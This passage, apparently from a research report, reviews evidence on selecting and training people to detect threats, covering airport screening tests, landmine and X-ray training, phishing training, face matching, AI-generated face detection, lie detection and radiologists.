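In a later round of undercover tests at 20 airports, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, and classified the results. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source who said the checkpoints had failed more than half the time. Asked if the failure rate was 80%, the source said that was "in the ballpark." *Aviation Security*, a 2019 review by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, left out the results of the TSA's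 own covert tests for security reasons.

The most recent US tests have produced no public failure rate either. The inspector general issued a classified report on them on 1 November 2025. In March 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the inspector general had identified serious vulnerabilities, and that investigators questioned whether scanners could detect threats in shoes now that passengers may keep them on. The department had restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them a leader of the TSA, which would have to fix the problem.

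European authorities publish little more. In February 2016 EU inspectors ran 24 tests at Cologne-Bonn airport, according to the German broadcaster DW. Staff found 6 of 12 hidden items when they did not know that inspectors were coming, and only 3 of 12 when they did. With so few tests, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 40% of the time. The European Commission's *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EC) N° 300/2008* (2026) puts airports' and authorities' compliance with security rules at about 80%, stable since 2010, but this is not a detection rate. The Commission also found that countries still need to standardise how they certify X-ray operators, which makes it hard to compare screeners across borders.

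No agency appears to have published evidence that selecting screeners by test made them miss fewer real threats, or even fail fewer covert tests. The closest evidence is the correlation with projected threats, and it comes from people who already had the job. Covert tests are also too few to show whether selection helps. Showing reliably that it had raised the hit rate from 70% to 74% would take about 2,000 tests of each group of screeners, compared with 70 in the leaked American round and 24 in Cologne. The results of many of those tests would depend on a pat-down or a faulty machine rather than on how well the screener reads X-rays.

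An airport could use projected threats to get the numbers. It could test all its applicants, hire some without looking at their scores, train them all in the same way, and compare how well high and low scorers detect projected threats a year later. This would mean employing some low scorers as screeners, but airports that hire without a test already do that.

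## Training people to find hidden bombs, mines and phishing emails

Training and experience are probably most of the reason why Hättenschwiler and colleagues' professional screeners outperformed students. But some training programmes have multiplied the number of threats that people find, while others have made almost no difference. To tell whether a programme works, a study needs an untrained comparison group, because people usually do better on a test the second time they take it. It also needs to test people on targets they have not practised on, to show whether the skill transfers.

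### Teaching soldiers an expert's way of finding mines

The largest gains come from a programme that taught American soldiers to find landmines. The US Army's handheld detector, the AN/PSS-12, responds to metal, but many modern mines have plastic bodies and only tiny metal parts. *Mine detection expertise and training based on expert skill* (Staszewski, 2002) reports that soldiers who tried the detector in 1991 found nearly all the mines with plenty of metal, but only 3% of the imitation M14s, which are small plastic anti-personnel mines.

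James Staszewski, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, studied people who already found mines well and tried to teach others their methods, whereas the later IED-2 study looked for soldiers with a gift for spotting bombs. Staszewski began with two operators who had long experience of mine clearance. They found low-metal mines far more often than the soldiers in the Army's tests, who used the same detector, and they handled the detector differently from how the Army taught. *Information processing analysis of human land mine detection skill* (Staszewski, 1999) set out a first model of what the two knew and did. Staszewski's team then filmed one of them at work and analysed the recordings second by second.

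According to Scientific American, the experts listened for clicks but also built up a mental picture of the buried object's outline and looked for familiar shapes. Jayatilaka, Sengeh and colleagues (2018) explain in *PETALS* that a detector starts to sound at a certain point as an operator moves it towards a mine, and a set of these points traces the edge of the mine's "metallic signature". An anti-personnel mine has a small, round signature, and an anti-vehicle mine has a larger, roughly box-shaped one.

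Staszewski reasoned that if the experts owed their success to technique rather than rare talent, ordinary soldiers should improve quickly once they learned it. He tested this on 20 combat engineers who had just finished the Army's standard course. Before any extra training, they found 57% of the imitation mines, including 91% of the metal anti-tank mines but only 16% of the M14s. One group then spent 12 to 15 hours practising the experts' technique, while the other served as a control group. Afterwards, the trained soldiers found 94% of the mines overall and detected M14s at more than six times the control group's rate.

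Staszewski also writes that the trained soldiers' overall hit rate was three times the control group's. That would put the control group at about 31%, far below the 57% that the two groups averaged before training. He does not explain the drop, so the rise from 57% to 94% is a safer measure of the overall gain.

The skill transferred to real mines. The soldiers had practised on hockey pucks with small pieces of metal inside, and eight of them later searched a gravel road for real mines that the Army had made safe. They found 97% of the mines, including every M14, and each soldier found at least 90%. With everyone so close to the maximum, there was little difference between soldiers for a selection test to predict, at least in hit rate.

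A much shorter course also produced large gains. In September 2001, instructors at Fort Polk in Louisiana trained engineers who were preparing to go to Kosovo. The soldiers first searched the test lanes with the old technique. They then took a 20- to 30-minute class, practiced for a few minutes each, and searched the lanes again.

| Mine | Type | Found with the old technique | Found with the new technique |
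|---|---|---|---|
| M15 | Anti-tank, metal | 56 of 75 (75%) | 58 of 62 (94%) |
| M16 | Anti-personnel, metal | 54 of 75 (72%) | 58 of 62 (94%) |
| VS 2.2 | Anti-tank, low metal | 66 of 225 (29%) | 159 of 186 (85%) |
| PMA3 | Anti-personnel, low metal | 106 of 300 (35%) | 215 of 248 (87%) |
| M14 | Anti-personnel, very low metal | 65 of 375 (17%) | 235 of 310 (76%) |

This exercise had no control group. Some soldiers may have remembered where the mines were, and the smaller totals in the last column suggest that not everyone took the second test. But memory alone seems unlikely to have raised the hit rate for M14s from 17% to 76%, and the first experiment, which had a control group, also suggests that the training helped.

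More seriously, Staszewski's report gives only hit rates, even though his team developed a cheap way to score false alarms. Part of the gain may therefore have come from a greater readiness to report a mine. Recognising outlines ought to help most in reducing false alarms, because it lets the operator tell a mine from scrap.

The Fort Polk results also make it less clear why the training worked. The officer in charge wrote that there was no time to teach pattern recognition in detail. The camera system that checks whether a soldier has swept all the ground never worked properly, and the instructors stopped using it after the second day. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from simpler changes in how soldiers used the detector. Longer practice still seems to have mattered for the hardest targets, since the soldiers with 12 to 15 hours of training later found every M14. Staszewski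 concluded that shorter courses led to lower hit rates for low-metal mines, though he cautioned that the courses also differed in other ways.

The Army adopted the new technique in February 2002. But such a skill takes continued practice to maintain. Operators of the Army's next mine detector, which added ground-penetrating radar, found a smaller share of imitation mines after as little as 30 days without practice.

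### Practice with X-ray images

Mines of one type have much the same signature, but a screener has to recognise weapons of many shapes among other objects. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues (2004) tested what people learn from practising this. Sixteen young adults searched X-rays of cluttered bags for knives in five sessions of 300 images, 20% of which contained a knife. The computer told them after each answer whether they were right. In the first four sessions each person looked for the same four knives, and in the fifth for four new ones. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

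| | First session | Fourth session | Fifth session (new knives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 71% | 80% | 76% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Sensitivity (d'), calculated from the average rates | 2.20 | 2.59 | 2.46 |
| Share of knives that people looked at | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| Hit rate when they looked at the knife | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Average time before correctly clearing a bag | 3.9 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

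Practice made people better at recognising a knife when they looked at it but no more likely to look at it, probably because luggage has no regular layout. In Peltier and Becker's terms, it reduced identification errors but not selection errors. McCarley and colleagues suggest that people learned to piece together fragments of a camouflaged object, such as a bit of blade and a handle, into a shape they knew. They advise trainers to focus on recognition rather than teach a pattern of eye movements.

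About two thirds of the gain in recognition carried over to the new knives. The hit rate for knives that people looked at had risen by 12 percentage points during practice, and it fell by only 4 when the new knives appeared. But this was an easy test of transfer, since the new targets were also knives and people knew in advance they would look different. Someone who had practised on knives might gain much less when searching for a bomb. McCarley and colleagues therefore recommend training screeners on as wide a range of threats as possible.

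The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the task. Performance dropped when the knives changed, which is better evidence of learning, because familiarity with the buttons and the bags would have carried over in full. By the end, people also cleared harmless bags in almost half the time. Faster clearing did no harm when one bag in five held a knife, but it could at an airport, where threats are rare.

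X-Ray Tutor, a training program for airport screeners, provides the variety that McCarley and colleagues recommend. It first shows threats from an easy angle. As each screener improves, it rotates the threats, lays other objects over them and fills the bags. It makes new combinations of threats and bags each time so that screeners can't memorise the pictures. *Change of search time and non-search time in X-ray baggage screening* (Koller, Drury and Schwaninger, 2009) compared 98 screeners who had used the program for six months with 95 from the same airport who had not. Both groups averaged about three years' experience.

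The trained screeners had a higher hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate, so they were better at telling threats from harmless items, not just readier to stop a bag. Koller and colleagues disguised the actual scores for security reasons, but they reported statistics from which the gaps can be estimated. After adjustment for age, sex and experience, the trained group was ahead by about 1.8 standard deviations for homemade bombs, 0.9 for guns and 0.7 for knives. Hiring the top fifth of applicants with the X-Ray Object Recognition Test might raise average performance by about 0.57 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different tests, but training appears to have improved performance more than selection could, especially for bombs, which are less familiar than guns and knives.

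As in the knife experiment, most of the improvement seems to have been in recognition. Koller and colleagues estimated from response times how long screeners spent searching and how long they spent on everything else, mainly recognising the object and deciding. The trained group was faster at the second part for every kind of threat. It searched faster only when the threat was a bomb or belonged to a miscellaneous group that included gas sprays and tasers.

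Koller and colleagues do not report assigning screeners to the groups at random, so keener or better screeners may have ended up in the trained group. The test was also part of the training software, and Schwaninger, one of the researchers, helped develop both. The gains may therefore be smaller at a checkpoint than on the test.

Six months of training made a large difference, but years in the job made no clear difference once the researchers took age into account. A checkpoint is a poor place to learn because real threats are rare and screeners get little feedback except on projected threats.

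### Courses for spotting roadside bombs

Success in training people to find mines encouraged the US military to try similar training for bombs that soldiers find by eye. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Visual Detection of IEDs* (2010) cited Staszewski's results and described two prototypes. One repeatedly showed soldiers pictures of bombs to teach them what the devices looked like. The other let soldiers get to know a virtual town and then tested whether they noticed changes. The second approach suits camouflaged bombs, which may be easier to notice as changes in the roadside than as objects. At the time, the researchers had not yet tested whether either prototype worked.

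The Army did test a different program, the Threat Detection Skills Trainer. In *Improving Visual Threat Detection*, Zimmerman, Leins and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 43 soldiers, few of whom had ever deployed, to spend half an hour on either the trainer or puzzles such as sudoku. Soldiers using the trainer clicked on suspicious places in photographs, read why experienced soldiers thought those places were dangerous, and answered questions about what an enemy might be planning. Both groups took the same kinds of test before and after.

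Soldiers improved on most measures. They marked 16% more of the dangerous places in photographs, and they spotted 55% of the changes between two versions of a picture, up from 47%. But those who did puzzles improved about as much as those who used the trainer. Without the puzzle group, the researchers could easily have credited the trainer with gains that came from taking the tests twice.

The trainer may still help, because with about 21 soldiers in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large benefit, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. Soldiers also said they found the trainer valuable, but such opinions are weak evidence that a course works.

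Experienced soldiers may not have had much expertise to pass on. The trainer grew out of an earlier experiment, which Zimmerman, Mueller and colleagues (2011) describe in *Improving Soldier Threat Detection Skills in the Operational Environment*. In that experiment, soldiers who had deployed more often were only slightly more accurate at finding threats in photographs. Staszewski's experts, by contrast, found low-metal mines that most soldiers missed. The photographs also had no certain right answers, because a place counted as dangerous if experienced soldiers had marked it, whether or not anyone had ever found a bomb there. A trainee could therefore learn to agree with those soldiers without getting better at finding bombs.

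The correct answers were more certain in the Army's tracker course, because the instructors had made the tracks themselves. Schweitzer and Davison (2014), in *Tracker Mindset for Explosive Device Emplacement Indicator Detection*, taught 28 soldiers, most of them engineers, for about eight hours over two days. The soldiers first learned in a classroom how the eye works and how trackers read footprints. They then practiced on a sand volleyball court divided into plots. Small teams acted out events, such as burying a container, and the rest of the class used the marks to work out what had happened.

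Scores rose by 185% on a written test, 35% on a test with photographs of tracks, and 28% on a test in the sand. The first increase is unsurprising, since the written test covered what the soldiers had just learned. The other two gains are each about one standard deviation. But there was no control group, and the tests after training used the same photographs and similar scenes in the sand as the tests before it. Zimmerman and colleagues' soldiers improved by about 0.6 standard deviations at finding threats in photographs whether or not they had used the trainer, so repetition could account for much of the trackers' gain too.

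The scoring raises another doubt. Schweitzer and Davison counted the correct details each soldier wrote down, so someone who wrote more after the course could score higher without seeing more. Their results show that people can learn to describe tracks in sand within two days. But they acknowledge that they did not test whether the soldiers found more bombs, so it is unclear whether the training would help on a road in Afghanistan.

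### The phishing trial

Phishing emails trick the reader into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Training people to recognise them is far more common than training people to find mines. Many employers send staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this method at UC San Diego Health, a large American health system. Their study is the largest controlled experiment in this section, with 19,789 employees and eight monthly rounds of emails.

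The health system randomly divided the staff into five groups of about 3,950 people each. When people in the control group clicked on a fake phishing link, they saw only an error page. The other four groups each saw a different lesson. The lesson was either a page to read or a set of questions, and it either gave general advice or explained the warning signs in the email that had just fooled them.

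Trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, averaged across all the emails. The choice of email affected the click rate far more than training did, as these six examples show.

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| DocuSign document | 11.1% | 9.8% to 10.2% |
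| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9% to 27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

The health system also required all staff to take a longer online course once a year. Those who had just taken it were no less likely to click than those who had taken it many months before. This comparison was not randomised, but Ho and colleagues adjusted for the type of email, the month and each person's earlier failures.

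The effect was small partly because staff received very little training. Only people who clicked saw a lesson, so about four in ten of the staff in the trained groups never saw one. These groups opened 15,332 lessons, or roughly one per person in eight months. They completed only 24% of the lessons and spent less than ten seconds on more than half. The 1.7-point benefit is therefore an average over everyone in the trained groups, including people who had not yet seen a lesson. The benefit to those who did see one could be several times larger, but it would still be small compared with a 31% click rate.

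Making people finish the lessons might not solve the problem. Among staff whose lessons had questions, those who had completed at least one were later about 19% less likely to click than those who had completed none. But people who choose to finish a lesson may be more careful anyway. Among staff who got a page to read, each additional completed lesson was associated with an 18.5% higher chance of clicking. Only people who kept clicking had the chance to complete several lessons, so this doesn't show that reading did harm.

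Other field trials have also produced weak results. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month experiment by Lain and colleagues with 14,000 employees, in which people who received training were more likely to fall for later phishing emails than those who did not. In a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), the training helped a little, but no more than an email warning staff that future failures would have consequences. This suggests much of the benefit comes from reminding people to be suspicious. If so, staff may have changed their criterion without getting better at telling phishing from genuine email, and may have ignored more genuine messages. Ho and colleagues counted only clicks on fake phishing emails, so their data can't show whether this happened.

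*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) tested mandatory lessons for staff. In what appears to be the same study, employees were half as likely to be fooled after a year, according to Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025). But a fall over time is weak evidence that training works unless an untrained group received the same emails, because click rates also depend on the email. UC San Diego Health could have cut its click rate from 31% to under 2% just by switching from an email about vacations to one about passwords.

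### What the successful programmes did differently

The most obvious difference is the amount of practice with feedback. Before the knives changed, McCarley and colleagues' participants had judged 1,200 bags and were told after each one whether they were right. An employee at UC San Diego Health received eight fake emails in eight months. Those who didn't click got no feedback, so they could not tell whether they had recognised the trick or had just been too busy to open the message.

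But practice time doesn't fully explain the results. The engineers at Fort Polk improved greatly in less than an hour, while half an hour with the Threat Detection Skills Trainer made no measurable difference. The engineers learned a specific physical technique that corrected a weakness in their Army training, whereas the trainer offered more general lessons about where threats might be and why. Advice on phishing can be just as hard to apply, since many of the warning signs, such as urgency or an unfamiliar sender, also occur in genuine emails.

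Training also works better when the threat doesn't change. An M14 mine has much the same metallic signature wherever it is buried, but when phishing emails about passwords stop working, a criminal can write about vacations instead. Homemade bombs also vary, yet X-Ray Tutor's users had their largest advantage in detecting them. Training can therefore work on varied threats if people see enough examples and the examples have something visible in common. A convincing phishing email may have nothing in its text that distinguishes it from a real one.

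People also need to be looking for threats, and a course that teaches them to recognise one may not make them check for it on a busy day. Soldiers on a mine lane know it contains mines and have no other task, whereas hospital staff open email to get their work done. Competing work also weakened monitoring in Parasuraman's flight simulation.

The evidence for all these explanations is indirect. The programmes differed in many ways, and nobody has varied the amount of practice, the feedback and the stability of the targets one at a time. Staszewski did not try to separate the effects of his training aids. The phishing trial was also the hardest test, because it measured behaviour at work over months, while the mine and tracker courses mostly tested people soon after training, when they knew they were being tested. It is also unclear whether gains from courses in comparing faces last and carry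 over to the job.

Training also affects how much an employer can gain from selection. It left little difference in performance among the soldiers who searched for real mines, but Hättenschwiler and colleagues' trained screeners still differed. An employer could find out which case applies by training a small group first and then measuring how much its members' performance differs.

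## Matching faces and detecting lies

Passport officers compare faces to catch impostors, and some airport and police officers watch people's behaviour to catch liars. Researchers have found that people differ greatly in their ability to compare faces but almost not at all in their ability to detect lies. An employer could therefore gain a lot by choosing the best performers for face comparison, but next to nothing by doing the same for lie detection.

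### Passport officers

*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested staff at the Sydney Passport Office, who had worked there for more than eight years on average. In the first test, 34 students walked from desk to desk, and at each desk an officer had ten seconds to decide whether a photograph on a laptop showed the student. About half of the photographs showed a different student of the same sex, chosen for their resemblance. The 30 officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. If impostors are the targets, that is a hit rate of 86%, a false-alarm rate of 6% and a d' of about 2.6.

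Real impostors are probably harder to catch. The valid photographs were only a few days old, and a criminal can look for a passport whose owner looks more like them than a fellow student would. Real impostors are also rare, and *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals fail to detect fake IDs when few IDs are fake.

A week after the first test, the same group of 30 officers, with two replaced, took the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which consists of 40 pairs of photographs taken minutes apart with different cameras. They averaged 79%, against 81% for the general public. Two years later, White and colleagues had 27 officers and 38 students compare pairs of photographs, some taken years apart. The officers took much longer over each pair but were not reliably more accurate overall. Years of service did not predict accuracy on any of the three tests. White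 and colleagues suspect that officers learn little from experience because they rarely find out whether a decision was right.

The officers differed greatly, however. Some made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing would give 50%. Luck explains only part of this variation. Scores on the Glasgow test had a standard deviation of 10.4 percentage points. If all the pairs were equally hard, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 6.4 points among people of identical skill. Subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation of about 8 points for differences in skill. An office that hired the top fifth of scorers could then expect them to average about 88% on another test of the same kind, 9 points above the average for all scorers.

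The gain at the counter is less certain. Among the 28 officers who took both tests, Glasgow scores correlated 0.43 with how well the officers caught impostors in person, but with so few officers the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.69. Glasgow scores did not predict who would accept valid photographs, perhaps because nearly every officer accepted nearly all of them.

Some passport officers also check the work of face-recognition software, which makes them overseers of an automated system. The software searches a database and lists faces that resemble an applicant's, and the officer decides whether any of them is the same person. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, officers who did this about 60 times a day performed no better than untrained students, making mistakes on roughly half of the lists. The task is hard partly because the software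 has already picked out the most similar faces.

A wrong verdict from a machine makes face matching even harder. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, people compared pairs of faces labelled to indicate whether they matched. They were generally less accurate when the label was wrong than when it was inconclusive.

### Super-recognisers

People who are exceptionally good with faces are called super-recognisers. Psychologists discovered the first few by accident while developing tests for people who have trouble recognising faces, according to *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*. Researchers still disagree about how to identify super-recognisers and how much better than average they are.

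Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, defined super-recognisers fairly strictly, as people who had scored at least two standard deviations above average on three tests, and at least 1.5 above on a fourth if they had taken one. Some of these tests measure memory for faces and others, such as the Glasgow test, measure matching.

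Using several tests reduces the risk of choosing someone who was lucky or who is good at only one kind of face task. If two tests correlate 0.43, people who score two standard deviations above average on one will average only about 0.9 standard deviations above average on the other. White and colleagues report that scores on the same matching task are very stable over time, but that memory for faces only weakly predicts matching. An office that needs people to compare photographs should therefore test them on that task. The test should also be hard enough to separate the best performers. The super-recognisers in one of Gray and colleagues' experiments averaged 39.8 out of 40 on the Glasgow test, which leaves almost no room to rank them.

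As a group, super-recognisers are also better than other people at recognising partly covered faces and at detecting realistic masks and digitally blended photographs. But Gray and colleagues cite an experiment with deepfake videos in which super-recognisers were no more accurate than anyone else.

### Courses in comparing faces

Most agencies rely on training instead. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 11 courses for police, border, passport and intelligence staff. All of them taught facial anatomy and told trainees to compare faces feature by feature. The study then tested four of the courses, comparing trainees with people who took unrelated or ineffective training.

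| Course | Trainees | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | None on three tests |
| Half-day class | 204 staff of an Australian government agency | None on three tests |
| Three-day class | 32 staff of a British police service | Small gain on the Glasgow test, none on casework |

The casework test paired police mugshots with poor images such as stills from security cameras, the kind of comparison the three-day class was meant to improve. After the class, trainees scored 72% on the test and the comparison group scored 71%.

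After the half-day class, 93% of trainees believed that they had improved, so an agency that relied on their opinions would have concluded that the course worked. Such a course could even do harm if it raises people's confidence but not their accuracy. Fewer than half of the 11 courses mentioned that identifying unfamiliar faces is difficult.

Longer training may still help. Forensic facial examiners, who compare faces slowly and in detail for criminal investigations, tend to be more accurate than novices. They also rely more on individual features, which suggests that they differ from novices in method as well as talent. Towler and colleagues point out that examiners receive long mentoring from senior staff, with feedback on their decisions. But examiners may also have chosen the job, or been hired for it, because they were already good with faces. Following new recruits for several years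 would help separate the two explanations.

The short courses also gave feedback, so a few practice exercises with feedback are evidently not enough. Participants in McCarley and colleagues' study, by comparison, had 1,200 bags to learn from. Towler and colleagues recommend that agencies also consider hiring people with a natural aptitude, combining several people's judgements, or combining people with algorithms. According to Gray and colleagues, the best algorithms already match faces more accurately than typical people, so an ordinary person who checks an algorithm's decisions can introduce errors.

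### Faces that no one has

AI-generated faces pose a different problem, because the viewer has to judge whether the person exists. In *Too good to be true*, James Dunn and colleagues found that 36 super-recognisers did 15% better at this than a typical sample, and 7% better than 89 motivated volunteers. The 7% gap is 0.55 standard deviations. If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen super-recogniser would beat a randomly chosen volunteer about 65% of the time.

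Generated faces tend to be unusually average and symmetrical, and super-recognisers, unlike the other volunteers, were more likely to judge the most average ones to be artificial. Gilbert (2026) reports in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* that Dunn suspects there may be a separate group of people who are exceptionally good at spotting AI faces. Some ordinary volunteers did better than some super-recognisers, but repeated testing would be needed to show whether the same people kept doing well.

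Gray and colleagues used faces from a newer generator, StyleGAN3. Some participants first had five minutes of training, in which they saw typical flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or badly drawn hair, and got feedback on 10 practice faces.

| | Super-recognisers | Ordinary volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| AI faces caught, untrained | 41% | 31% |
| AI faces caught, trained | 64% | 51% |
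| Sensitivity (d'), untrained | 0.02 | −0.49 |
| Sensitivity (d'), trained | 0.74 | −0.07 |

A negative d' means that untrained volunteers called real faces artificial more often than they did AI faces. Untrained super-recognisers did no better than guessing. Training helped both groups by a similar amount, so trained super-recognisers did best. Training also made people more willing to call a face artificial, but the higher d' shows that trained volunteers were also better at telling real faces from AI ones. Gray and colleagues recruited new volunteers for the trained groups, so the trained and untrained groups may have differed in other ways.

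The training may not stay useful for long, because it depends on flaws that better generators no longer produce. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a research review, found that detection generally gets harder as images become more realistic and visible flaws disappear.

Skill at spotting AI faces may not extend to other AI output either. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), 172 people judged 40 faces and 40 voices, half of them artificial. On average they did better than chance at both, but the study found no evidence that people who were good with faces were also good with voices. Tests of only 40 items could miss a weak relationship, and Ivory and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment's design may explain the result.

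### Judging who is lying

People are much worse at detecting lies than at matching faces. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined studies in which 24,483 people without training or special aids judged whether others were lying. They were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 47% of the lies but mistook 39% of the truthful statements for lies, which gives a d' of about 0.2, compared with 2.6 for the passport officers facing live applicants.

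An average close to chance could still hide a few excellent judges. The same two researchers looked for them in a 2008 meta-analysis of 247 samples, *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*. Scores in such studies always vary, so they had to estimate how much of the variation was luck. The basic idea is the one applied above to the passport officers:

true variance = observed variance − p(1 − p) / n

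Here p is the average accuracy and n is the number of statements each person judges. If p is 0.54 and n is 20, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is also 11 points, there is no sign that anyone is better than anyone else. If it is 15 points, the standard deviation of people's true accuracy is about 10 points.

After correction, people's ability to detect lies had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The best judges were no more accurate than the top scorers would be by luck if everyone had equal ability. Even a test that perfectly identified the top fifth of judges would therefore improve detection by less than 1.5 percentage points.

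People differed more in how readily they disbelieved others than in how well they told lies from truths. In signal detection terms, judges have different criteria but almost the same sensitivity. A police force that promoted the officers who caught the most liars could therefore be promoting those most inclined to disbelieve people.

In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) compared two explanations for why people detect lies poorly. People may look for the wrong signs, in which case teaching them the right ones should help, or liars may give few signs. Hartwig and Bond concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong signs, and that the main problem is that liars and honest people behave too similarly. If so, selecting people for their skill at reading behaviour, or training them in it, would improve lie detection only slightly.

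### The claim that there are "wizards"

The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman nevertheless claimed in 2004 to have found 29 "wizards" who could detect lies with great accuracy. According to the Paul Ekman Group's *Wizards of Lie Detection*, the researchers showed tens of thousands of people videos of ten speakers, half of whom were lying. Only about 5% of the viewers did better than chance.

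That is close to what guessing would produce. Someone who tosses a coin for each of ten speakers has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right and about a 1% chance of getting at least nine. Among 20,000 people tossing coins, about 215 would get at least nine right.

O'Sullivan and Ekman gave high scorers further tests, which would remove most of the lucky guessers. But one guesser in 18 would get at least eight of ten right on another test, so some would probably remain if the researchers started with enough people. A published critique concluded that chance could explain the results O'Sullivan and Ekman had attributed to wizardry, but it did not rule out that real wizards exist. A longer test could show whether any one person has real skill, since only about one guesser in 84,000 would judge at least 40 of 50 new speakers correctly.

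### Behaviour detection officers

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) staffed a large programme on the assumption that officers could spot dangerous people by watching them. By 2012 the TSA had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million on the programme since 2007. The officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception, usually for less than 30 seconds each, and gave points for each sign. A passenger with enough points was searched and asked some casual questions. If more signs appeared, the officers called the police.

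GAO reviewed the evidence in 2013 and found that it did not support the programme. The research they examined put people's ability to detect deception from behaviour at the same 54%. The government had published its own study in 2011, in which the officers were between 4 and 52 times as likely to identify a high-risk passenger as random selection was, depending on the definition of high risk. But GAO found serious flaws in the comparison:

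- The officers knew which passengers they had selected at random and may have searched them less carefully.
- Passengers selected for their behaviour started with more points, so they were more likely to reach the threshold for calling the police, and therefore to be arrested.
- Most arrests in that group were for reasons such as outstanding warrants, drunkenness or suspected illegal entry into the country, which are poor evidence of a threat to a plane.

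Officers also applied the signs very differently. Over two years, they referred between 0 and 26 passengers for every 160 hours of work, and at least 76 of the 2,199 officers referred nobody. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than anything else GAO measured. Differences between passengers may account for some of it, but 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said some of the signs were subjective. This fits the finding that people differ in their readiness to suspect others, although referral rates alone are not enough to tell which officers were right more often.

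GAO recommended limiting the programme's funding, and the Department of Homeland Security disagreed. In 2017 GAO examined a revised list of 36 signs and found that the TSA had no valid evidence for 28 of them. The TSA had cited 178 documents, of which only three provided valid evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog*. GAO also reported that year that the TSA had no data on the programme's effectiveness. RTI worked on tests for selecting behaviour detection officers, but no selection test can make an uninformative sign useful. If a sign does not distinguish dangerous passengers from nervous ones, an officer who is excellent at noticing it will be no better at finding the dangerous ones.

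### Cues and feedback

People can differ in a detection skill only if there is a cue to detect. Two photographs of the same person share features that some viewers recognise better than other viewers do, so people can have a talent for matching faces. To improve, they also need to find out when they were wrong, and passport officers seldom do. Staszewski's trainees had both a stable cue, the metallic outline of a mine, and practice with feedback, and nearly all of them became very good at finding mines.

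Liars, by contrast, have a reason to hide any cue, and may leave too few for anyone to become good at detecting lies. AI-generated faces do contain cues, but these change with each new generator, so someone who is good at spotting such faces this year may need retraining or retesting next year.

A serious objection is that lie-detection experiments may remove the cues that give lies away. Participants often watch a video of a stranger telling an unimportant lie and cannot ask questions. In *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) argue that people detect lies more accurately when the stakes are high or when accusing someone has few social consequences. Tim Levine's laboratory has found that subtle differences in communication style can greatly change how accurately people detect lies, according to the National Communication Association (2009).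 GAO noted promising results from interviewers who ask unexpected questions. Some people may be much better than others at drawing out signs of a lie, but a test in which everyone watches the same video could not measure this difference.

Given this objection, the meta-analyses show only that people barely differ when they passively judge strangers, and this may not be true of skilled questioning. The objection does little to defend the airport programme, because its officers usually picked out passengers after a brief look. Some of ten Brinke and colleagues' evidence also concerns unconscious reactions, such as changes in the brain or body, which are of little use to an employer unless they affect what people decide.

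The objection matters more for overseers of AI, because they can often do more than look at finished output. They can run a program, check a source or ask a system a question they already know the answer to. A selection test in which applicants only judge whether an output looks wrong would not measure how well they do these things.

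## Reading medical images with and without AI advice

Radiologists search images for disease that most patients do not have, and many now use software that marks suspicious areas or suggests a diagnosis. These radiologists also have to notice when the software is wrong, and someone who is good at finding disease may not be good at that.

### How much radiologists differ

Doctors call the hit rate "sensitivity" (which is not the same as d') and the correct-rejection rate "specificity". *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* compared 28 radiologists who read the same 200 mammograms. Their hit rates ranged from 63% to 97%, and their false-alarm rates from 15% to 66%.

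Luck probably accounts for much of the 34-percentage-point range in hit rates, because each radiologist saw only about 30 cancers. If the cancers were all equally hard to detect, chance would typically spread the hit rates of 28 equally skilled people over about 27 points. The false-alarm rates are more precise because they are based on about 170 images without cancer. Chance would spread them over only about 15 points, but they ranged over 51. The radiologists therefore clearly differed in how often they raised false alarms, but the evidence that they differed in how many cancers they could find is much weaker.

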